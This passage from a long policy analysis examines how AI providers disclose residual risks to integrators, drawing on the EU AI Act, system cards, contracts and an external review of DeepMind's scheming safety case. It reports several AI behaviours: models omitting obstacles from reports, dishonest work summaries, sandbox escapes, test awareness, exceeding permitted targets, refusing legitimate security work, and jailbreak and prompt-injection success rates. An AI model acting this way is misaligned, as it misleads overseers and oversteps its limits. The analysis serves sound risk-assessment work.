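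Signing the code of practice is optional, but Article 53 also binds providers that don't sign, and they must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Article 53 sets no deadline for answering an integrator, so a company building on xAI's models can't rely on the code's 14-day deadline.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual calculations), although the Commission is reviewing this threshold. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties as notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattacks. Providers must also evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing.

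Article 55 doesn't require providers to send integrators any of the results. An integrator could claim them only under the general duty in Article 53. Otherwise, it could read whatever the provider publishes.

This hardly matters for the discharge letters, because these evaluations mostly concern other dangers. It matters more to a company whose chatbot gives medication advice. That company needs to know how often testers got past the model's safeguards, and whether they did so in conversations like those its users have. Providers have a legitimate reason to keep successful attack prompts secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but they could still report the success rates.

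### Written agreements for high-risk systems

The Act sets stricter rules for integrators that make *high-risk* systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or school admissions, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices.

Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a component for it to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* marks this paragraph as amended in July 2026, and the paragraph's list of components now names AI models. A legal briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), notes that the new cooperation duties first appeared in the final negotiations and were not in any institution's negotiating mandate. The drafting history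 will therefore probably help little in deciding what counts as necessary information.

An integrator could use this agreement to obtain items that Annex XII lacks, such as omission rates, access to a fixed version for testing and notice of newly discovered faults. But legislators left the details to the two companies, and a small software firm has little leverage over a provider with thousands of customers. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which the firm could at least use in negotiations.

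Article 25(2) requires the maker of an AI system to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" when someone else turns that system into a high-risk one. For example, if a recruitment agency adapts a general office assistant to rank job applicants, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's maker must then give the agency this information, along with sufficient technical documentation and targeted access for testing. The maker has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, which most makers will have good reason to do.

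### What integrators and deployers must do with the information

Article 9 requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks, which includes judging whether the residual risk from each hazard is acceptable. This is close to the job of a hazard owner. Article 13 also requires the maker to give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks.

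Deployers have to follow these instructions and assign people to oversee the system. Teichmann explains that they must also monitor its performance, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and stop using it if it poses a risk. He argues that the Act gives each duty to the party with the most control and the best view of the harm, so that nobody can escape responsibility by blaming someone else. This is broadly right for integrators and deployers. The integrator has to tell the deployer how accurate the system is, but the law doesn't specifically entitle the integrator to the equivalent figure for the model inside it.

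Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had a similar gap. As passed, it required the developer of a high-risk system to tell deployers directly about the system's known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, how it had been evaluated, and how to monitor it. This list was more explicit than Annex XII, but the law was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A company that supplied only the underlying model would not usually have had these duties, because they applied to the developer of the high-risk system. Legislators have since postponed the law, and its content remains in dispute, so the 2024 text is more useful as a drafting model than as a guide to what developers must do today.

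The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Legislators moved the dates in the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explaining that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

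Model providers have had to help integrators meet their obligations since August 2025, but the obligations integrators would most need help with are still a year or more away. Until then, an integrator that asks a provider for omission rates has to rely on the Act's wording on capabilities and limitations.

The letter-drafting application may not be a high-risk system. Drafting letters is not among the uses in Annex III, and the application falls under Annex I only if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. If neither annex applies, the Act doesn't require the software company to keep a risk-management process or agree written terms with the model provider. Article 53 would still entitle the company to documentation, but the requirement that the documentation help it meet its obligations would have little effect.

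### The AI Office's first requests

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with providers, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

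The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The date of 29 August in an article on the legal site Mondaq must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had that week used its power to request information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited confirmation from a Commission spokesman the same day.

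TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, later said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty about copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they respond to outside safety recommendations. The Commission also asked how they monitor use of a model after release. Virkkunen did not mention any questions about the documentation that integrators receive. These priorities are understandable, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests. But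 the requests she described will do little to settle what Article 53(1)(b) requires.

In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

### Complaints by integrators

An integrator that gets no useful answer from a provider can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2). The Commission published a form for this on 31 July 2026 in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The integrator has to show that it builds on the provider's model, name the provider's contact point, describe the facts and identify the provisions it believes the provider has broken.

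If a provider refused to disclose a known omission rate, the software company could file a complaint with its precise question and the refusal as evidence, arguing that it lacks the "good understanding" that Article 53 requires providers to enable. A complaint doesn't establish a breach, but it could lead the AI Office to request the provider's test results and publicly explain how it interprets the article.

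Integrators have good commercial reasons not to complain to the Commission about a model provider. They can't complain anonymously, and the provider can see the file when it defends itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A company whose whole product runs on one provider's model would be accusing that provider by name. The Commission also keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing it. Because the Commission handles complaints confidentially, integrators may already have filed some without the public knowing.

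The hospital can't use this channel unless it built the application itself. The Commission has a separate tool for complaints about certain AI systems, but it doesn't cover breaches of Articles 53 to 55. If the hospital suspects that a model provider is withholding a known fault, it has to persuade its software company to complain.

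## Model cards, system cards and safety cases as records of remaining risk

An integrator that can't get test results from its provider can still read what the provider publishes. Large providers now release a long report with most new models, which contains far more about failures than Annex XII requires. But providers write these reports mainly to explain why a model was fit to release, so an integrator has to search them for the few findings that belong in its hazard log.

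### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short *model card* with every trained model. The card would list the uses the developers intended, the uses they advised against, and test results for different groups of people, such as error rates by age or skin type. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs. A camera maker could see from the card which faces the model handled worst and decide whether that mattered for its camera. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a 2025 newsletter article, compares the idea to a nutrition label.

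A foundation model has many uses, so no short table of error rates can describe it. Providers turned to longer reports, which they called *system cards* because the reports covered the filters and other safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and one for GPT-4 in 2023. According to the newsletter, competition then pushed the leading companies to write mostly about safety tests and much less about architecture and training data. The reports also grew longer. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, counted 319 pages in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

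A system card describes a model at launch. In 2025 OpenAI launched a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, to update some of the figures between launches. It covered harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and how a model ranks instructions from different sources, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. A company using a model to draft discharge letters would look first at factual errors, but a model that rarely invents facts may still leave them out.

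### Four stated problems as log entries

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Both companies reported problems with the new models. Four of them would fill the fields of a hazard log like this:

| | Unreported obstacles (OpenAI) | Weaker resistance to jailbreaks (OpenAI) | Leaving the sandbox (Anthropic) | Poor judgment of research (Anthropic) |
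|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model reports on its work without mentioning what blocked it | A user tricks the model into breaking its rules | An agent uses credentials or files it should not touch | The model cites barely relevant papers or overrates a finding's novelty |
| Conditions | Tasks with an obstacle, such as a missing file | Early tests, before OpenAI's changes | Over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox | Experts using the model on research scenarios |
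| Rate | Higher than for GPT-6 Astra | Higher than for GPT-6 Astra | 3.1% of scenarios | "Pervasive" |
| Safeguard in force | Instructions in OpenAI's own coding agent | Adjusted refusals | The integrator's own sandbox | Expert review, if the integrator provides it |
| Remaining risk | For the integrator to measure | For the integrator to measure | Depends on the integrator's setup | For the integrator to measure |

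Suppose the letter-drafting application lets the model fetch the patient's files itself, and the allergy file won't open. The worst outcome is a fluent letter that omits the allergies without warning. OpenAI acknowledges this type of failure in the overview of its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The overview says both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. "More likely" isn't a rate, but a company that has already measured omissions on GPT-6 Astra learns that it can't reuse the old figure. The software company can copy the hazard and its trigger into its log, but not the cause, which OpenAI is still investigating, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

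*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The software company isn't using Codex, so it would have to write its own instructions, perhaps telling the model to list every file it couldn't open. It could then remove the allergy file from a few hundred test records and count how many drafts mention that the file is missing.

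The jailbreak entry has less detail. OpenAI found that both models resisted jailbreaks less well than before and adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz regards this as a partial fix. The maker of a medication chatbot can't tell from OpenAI's summary whether its users' questions count as high-risk, or how often an attack still succeeds. OpenAI also tightened its restrictions on cybersecurity help and, according to Infobae, admitted that the models are now less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A company that sells security testing would need a log entry for refusals of legitimate requests.

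Anthropic's sandbox finding is the easiest to use. A *sandbox* is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. As Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains, Anthropic weakened one on purpose and gave the model tasks that it could mostly solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. An integrator shouldn't enter 3.1% as its own likelihood, because its agents are rarely in that position. If *q* is the share of its jobs in which the agent gets stuck *and* can reach something it shouldn't, a first estimate is

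$$P \approx q \times 0.031$$

If *q* is one job in a thousand, this gives about three cases in 100,000 jobs. As with the pressure sensor, the supplier provides one factor and the customer provides the other. The customer can lower its factor by storing credentials where the agent can't access them.

This estimate assumes that the model behaves in real use as it did in the test. Help Net Security reports that both new Claude models were more likely than Anthropic's other recent models to remark that they might be in a test, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI also found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. The evidence field should note when a precise rate comes from a test that the model may have recognised.

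Anthropic found the fourth problem while checking whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed a threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the card's finding that the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A company building a literature-review tool could copy this description of the hazard almost word for word, but would have to measure for itself how often its tool cites irrelevant work.

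System cards contain usable rates for some failures. Digital Applied cites one from Anthropic's June card, in which Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its coding work in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that makes coding tools could use 4.6% as a starting estimate and correct it with its own tests.

The provider doesn't give a residual risk rating that an integrator could copy for any of the four problems, and it couldn't do so without knowing the integrator's controls. Anthropic rates the overall risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, but that judgment supports its own decision to release the model. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what test results would have changed its mind about some thresholds. A hospital's hazard log at least has fixed grades that two people can apply to the same hazard.

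### Which safeguards an integrator buys

Providers run some tests on the model alone and others on the model inside their own products. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released earlier in 2026, both ways. On its chatbot site, claude.ai, the model works under a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that users don't write. Anthropic tested the model without one through the API, the connection that integrators use. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, in both single exchanges and longer conversations.

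Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the new models had become worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic addressed this mostly through the claude.ai system prompt and had not yet addressed it in the model's training. An integrator building a companion app on the same model would get the problem without that system prompt. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, Anthropic advises developers who use the API to add comparable safeguards themselves. That advice is an assumption of use, which a developer who reads only the headline results will miss.

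| Safeguard | Example | Does an integrator renting the model get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | GPT-6.2's adjusted refusals | Yes |
| The provider's filters on requests | Fable 5.2's blocks on high-risk cybersecurity and most biology research tasks | Yes, if it rents Fable; Mythos has looser ones |
| Instructions in the provider's own product | The claude.ai system prompt; the additions to Codex | No, it has to write its own |
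| Software around the provider's own product | Anthropic's browser tools | Only if it builds on those tools |

Filters also make it harder for an integrator to know which model it is testing. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security reports that when Fable blocks a request, Anthropic serves an answer from the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and from Opus 5 for biology. A laboratory software company would need to check whether this also happens in its application, since test results for Fable 5.2 wouldn't cover answers from the Opus models.

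Success rates for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, depend heavily on the test setup. Anthropic calls Opus 5 nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, and no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Real attackers may succeed more often, because they choose their attacks and keep trying whatever works.

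OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without those safeguards, so the two rates may not be comparable. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

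For its first rating, an integrator should use results for the model alone if the card includes them. It should treat figures from the provider's products as measurements of a different application, since its own might perform better. For example, a letter-drafting tool that accepts only patient records and doesn't let anyone chat with the model gives a jailbreaker much less opportunity to manipulate it than claude.ai does.

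### Measuring the documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 indicators. The ten developers scored in October 2023 averaged 37, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

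Some of the fall comes from the method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the new edition uses stricter versions of several indicators and scores DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's. The assessed models, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, are also several generations old.

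The index is a weak guide to whether an integrator can fill in its log. One indicator records whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, which is reasonable to track but irrelevant to allergy hazards. The finding that companies are especially secretive about how people use their models after release, and with what effects, is more relevant, because no integrator can fill that gap by testing its own product.

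Small developers' cards are much emptier. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, downloaded all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as of July 2024. They found sections with headings on risks, limitations, bias or similar topics in 64,116 cards, or 14%, but in 52,983 of these the developers had left the site's template unedited. After the researchers removed duplicates, 2,672 cards with their own risk content remained, about one in 170 of those downloaded. They used a language model to extract the individual risks, and a manual check of 50 cards found 90% agreement.

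Some of these entries would be useful in a hazard log. An integrator who reads a warning about texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) knows which input to test. Other entries, such as "makes mistakes", are too vague to be useful.

Rao and colleagues then compared the risks in the cards with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI:

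| Type of risk | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers wrote a lot about their models' technical weaknesses and little about what people might do with them. The size of the gap is uncertain. The shares for model cards count a copied paragraph each time it appears. Journalists are also more likely to report a deepfake fraud than an incomplete letter in one clinic, so the database probably understates the failures that matter most to our software company. And most cards on Hugging Face come from developers very different from Anthropic or OpenAI.

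Developers in the design study for *RiskRAG* (2025) said risk sections are left empty partly because they usually concentrate on technical documentation and often overlook risks. The tool drafts these sections from other cards and past incidents, and in tests it helped developers, designers and media professionals identify risks and ways to reduce them. It might make the cards fuller, but developers who accept its drafts without reading them would still be adding copied text.

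Legal liability doesn't make disclosure complete either. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose material risks and can face liability for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and still didn't in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information. Even when the researchers counted any mention of harm from AI as a match, 26% of incidents had no match.

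The law requires these companies to disclose risks that investors face, so the result is not surprising. A rule requiring hazard information for integrators could work better, but it would have to require specifics. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were much exposed to it.

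### An external review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case should be more useful than a model or system card, because its writers have to connect each test to a claim about safety. OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had introduced safety cases into its release process. Google DeepMind had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, in which Phuong and colleagues argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

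The argument is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances. On this reasoning, lacking either ability is enough to rule out such harm. Tests on simplified tasks indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked sufficient stealth or awareness.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praise DeepMind for setting out its argument and some of its weak points more explicitly than most developers do. But they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 or had written it as exploratory research, or whether it covered only the model or also its tools and memory. DeepMind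 applied the case to "internal deployment" without specifying whether that included the rest of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the case either, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers challenged the first step of DeepMind's argument with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own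 threshold. The CrowdStrike outage counts against DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind could reply that accidents are not scheming, but the premise doesn't depend on intent.

### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues then tried using DeepMind's safety case as a customer would. They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work beside people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The company already has an acceptable safety case for code written by humans, so its safety team only has to address the new ways an AI agent could go wrong. RobotCorp requires a very low risk of injury and wants losses from faulty code kept below $10 million.

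Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy played the safety experts and the decision-maker over 12 weeks. They first examined whether they could adopt DeepMind's case as a *component safety case*, which a supplier provides for its part and a customer includes in the safety argument for the whole product, and found three obstacles.

The first was oversight. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, where it could assume that certain checks existed and worked well. RobotCorp would buy the model without Google's staff or monitoring. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's case, presented as being about what the model cannot do, was really about control, meaning that measures around the model keep it in check. In the older industries' terms, Google's oversight was an assumption of use that RobotCorp could not meet.

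The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. It was more than $1 billion, at least 100 times the company's limit, so an agent could bankrupt RobotCorp without contradicting DeepMind's claim. The $1 billion figure was the reviewers' reading of "severe harm", but another reading would help RobotCorp only if DeepMind had meant close to $10 million, which the phrase hardly suggests.

Finally, the case contained unresolved objections, including some that DeepMind itself had raised. For example, a model that recognises a test might change its behaviour, and tools or memory might make it stealthier than it was in the evaluation.

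The team then limited the agent to product development, added monitoring of the generated code, and planned ways to withdraw harmful code and make the robots more resilient. It set the claim to last three months and required the company to revalidate the system before a new model version could merge code. The team still couldn't justify deployment because it had no evidence yet that the new controls would work, so the decision became whether to invest in developing them and gathering that evidence. The team listed 18 objections to its own case, most of them still open, and planned to drop DeepMind's argument from the next version.

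The trial was a role-play by a small group, with no real robots or code, so it can't show how often customers would meet these obstacles. Barrett worked on both the review and the trial, so the trial doesn't independently confirm the review's criticisms. But readers can find the mismatch between Google's oversight and a customer's in DeepMind's own claims, without relying on the role-play.

### What a component safety case would contain

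Barrett and colleagues propose that providers ship a safety justification with their models, borrowing much of its form from railway, car and industrial standards. It would start with the conditions under which the provider's claim holds and what each condition requires of the integrator. For RobotCorp, one condition might be that a person who understands the code must review every change before it reaches a robot. Its engineers could then check whether they have enough people who can do this.

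The provider would also describe the model's known failure modes, explain how an attacker or a scheming model could cause harm, and analyze the model's reliability. An integrator could then use this material to list hazards without having to discover each one by experiment. The letter-drafting company most needs the reliability analysis, because an omission rate is a measure of reliability.

Lastly, the provider would publish its capability tests in a form that lets integrators judge how capable a model their controls must withstand. A monitor that catches clumsy sabotage may be useless against a model that can write well-disguised code. The provider would specify which configuration it tested, so that integrators could tell when the results no longer applied. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so it would have had to revise such a document about every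 three months.

Barrett and colleagues go too far in writing that every other safety-critical market supplies this type of justification, since a medical device manufacturer may keep its risk files from the hospital. They are more persuasive in arguing that the lack of it in AI leaves each customer to design its own controls and prove that they work. A robotics company with a safety department might manage this, but the software company behind the discharge letters may have no safety engineer.

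Barrett and colleagues also explain why the safety case that is easiest to reuse may soon be unavailable. If a model lacked a dangerous ability, a customer could rely on that in any setting, whatever oversight the customer had in place. But the most capable models are gaining these abilities. A case that a model is safe because its goals are sound would be just as reusable, though the researchers know of no such case.

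### Why providers disclose less

Some of providers' reasons for withholding information are good. They treat training data and architecture as trade secrets, and they worry about rivals using their outputs to train models. But an integrator doesn't need to know the training data or architecture to keep a hazard log. Providers have a commercial reason to withhold a model's omission rate, because customers would learn how often the model fails, but the rate isn't a trade secret, since rivals would learn almost nothing from it about how to build the model.

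A provider can publish how often a model's attacks succeed without publishing the details of those attacks. In a test by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. The software makers need time to fix these flaws before anyone describes them in public. But OpenAI did publish the model's success rate in another test, on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports.

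The strongest reason for leaving numbers out is that a model has unlimited uses, so a number measured in one setting can mislead in another. Anthropic's 3.1% would mislead if an integrator copied it without mentioning that the sandbox had been weakened. This justifies publishing the test conditions next to every number, but not replacing the number with "more likely" or "pervasive", since those words also came from tests and are just as easy to misapply.

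Disclosure also attracts criticism. DeepMind published its argument, and six people spent about four person-months finding faults in it, while companies that publish only a summary give reviewers much less to criticize. The reviewers would like this kind of publication to become standard. A provider that finds it too burdensome could give a component case to customers in confidence, much as English health software manufacturers share their safety case reports with hospitals. Each customer would then have to judge a long technical argument without a published review to warn it that the oversight described there is someone else's responsibility.

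## Usage policies, contracts and liability

An integrator can build a product without reading a system card, but it must accept the provider's usage policy and commercial terms to use a hosted model. The policy and terms determine who must carry out certain controls and who pays when something goes wrong. They contain almost no evidence about the hazards.

### How a condition moves a hazard

A model may recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, and the provider can't rule this out. The provider can forbid medical use or allow it on a condition, such as a professional's review of each answer. An integrator that accepts the terms is responsible for meeting the condition. If a patient then receives an unreviewed answer, the provider can blame the integrator for breaking the terms.

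OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban some uses and set conditions on others. OpenAI bans real-money gambling. It allows tools that give tailored advice in licensed professions only with "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also requires human review before a customer automates high-stakes actions in twelve areas, including medicine, employment and the safety components of products.

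Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. It covers recommendations about individuals in eleven fields, such as medicine, credit and housing. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" each one, and the customer must tell the individual that AI helped to produce it. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full, which makes sense if the hazard is a wrongful refusal. In 2025 these requirements applied only to consumer-facing products, but they now apply to anyone who uses the model to make such recommendations. A software company that sells only to hospitals therefore has to check whether its product makes any.

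Whether Anthropic requires a doctor to review the discharge letters depends on how it defines the medical field. The definition includes diagnosing patients and adjusting their treatment, but excludes drafting and summarising that doesn't itself deliver a recommendation. A letter that only recounts the hospital stay probably doesn't need review, while one that suggests a new dose does. The application could therefore omit a penicillin allergy from a letter that Anthropic never required a doctor to read. OpenAI's rule probably does require a review, because an automatically sent letter can materially affect a patient's safety.

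Conditions can also change after an integrator has designed its controls. xAI requires business customers to follow its technical documentation when they build on its models, and it may update that documentation. Anthropic can change its commercial terms by posting the changes 30 days before they take effect, so an integrator has to keep checking the page.

### Policy conditions and safety conditions

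The railway supplier's condition for resetting an axle counter was tied to a specific hazard, and an engineer could prove that she had met it. The providers' conditions differ a good deal on these points:

| | Railway: resetting an axle counter | OpenAI: human review | Anthropic: qualified review | Anthropic: machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A train on track that the signals show as clear | Only the area, such as "medical" | Wrong advice or decisions in defined tasks | A machine strikes, crushes or burns someone |
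| Required performance | The signal stays red until a train has passed slowly | Not stated | The reviewer has relevant training and can change the result | The machine stops, or holds a safe state, if a person intervenes or the connection fails |
| Proof | A test with a parked wagon, checked by an assessor | None required in advance | None required in advance | None required in advance, but easy to test |

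Anthropic's machinery rule comes closest to a real safety condition. It requires the equipment, or a controller independent of the model, to enforce any limits on speed, force or temperature. An engineer can test this by unplugging the network cable and checking whether a robot arm stops.

Human review is much harder to check, because neither policy sets a standard for how many errors the reviewer must catch. If the model omits an allergy in a share *p* of letters and the doctor catches a share *c* of those omissions, the share of letters that go out with the error is

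$$R = p(1-c)$$

Suppose *p*, the share of letters with an omission, is 2%. A careful doctor who catches 80% of the omissions lets through 4 faulty letters in every 1,000, while a hurried one who catches 30% lets through 14. A hospital with either doctor could truthfully say that it follows the policy on human review.

Some usage policies can make it harder for an integrator to show that its product is safe. The maker of a medication chatbot needs to know how often users could jailbreak it, and the obvious way to find out is to try. But OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking without its prior authorisation. The providers have a good reason, since an attacker could claim to be doing research. OpenAI also allows model evaluation and benchmarking, so it is unclear which tests it prohibits. An integrator should get written permission for such tests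 and keep it with the results.

### Who pays under the contract

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement divide the cost of a failure in similar ways:

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether an output is fit to use | The customer alone | The customer, which must also warn its users to check facts |
| Warranty | The service matches its documentation; otherwise "as is" | Services and outputs "as is" |
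| Claims the provider covers | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its applications, its content or its breaches of the agreement | Those related to its inputs or to use that breaks the rules |
| Usual limit on other liability | Twelve months' payments | Twelve months' fees |
| Grounds for suspension | Breach, legal requirement, security emergency | Suspected breach, attack, legal reasons, sharply higher costs |

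OpenAI has since issued a version dated 1 January 2026. It keeps the limit on liability and the right to suspend, according to the copy archived by ConductAtlas.

Suppose the software company pays $4,000 a month for the model, and a court orders it to pay $500,000 to a patient because a letter omitted an allergy. The usual limit of one year's fees would let it recover at most $48,000 from the provider. To recover even that, it would have to show that the provider broke the contract, which is difficult when the provider has promised nothing about the accuracy of outputs.

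If the patient sued OpenAI instead, the May 2025 agreement would require the software company to cover the claim, since it is related to the company's application. The company would have to do so even if it had followed every rule, and the limit on liability wouldn't apply. Anthropic's version is narrower, but its "inputs" include the patient's record. Anthropic could argue that a claim about a letter is related to the record behind it, and the company could reply that the patient is complaining about the output.

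OpenAI's warranty would be more useful if the company's documentation gave an omission rate, because customers could then hold OpenAI to it. That gives providers another reason to leave such rates out. The agreement entitles customers to an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security once a year, so the company already gives them evidence about one type of control.

The cover for intellectual property claims is a better model for sharing a hazard, because the provider pays on condition that the customer applies a control. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend the cover to the model's outputs unless the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filtering or safety features. Neither company offers the same arrangement for physical injury, partly because the provider controls the training data but not medical use. OpenAI's service terms state that its services "are not intended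 for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", although the company also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare.

A customer that clicks "I agree" accepts responsibility for the outputs in general, without receiving the list of hazards and supporting evidence that a safety engineer would expect in a handover.

If a provider suspends the software company's access, the hospital loses its letter-drafting tool the same day, and Anthropic accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension. The hospital should record suspension as a hazard in its log, with a plan for writing letters by hand.

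### How providers check

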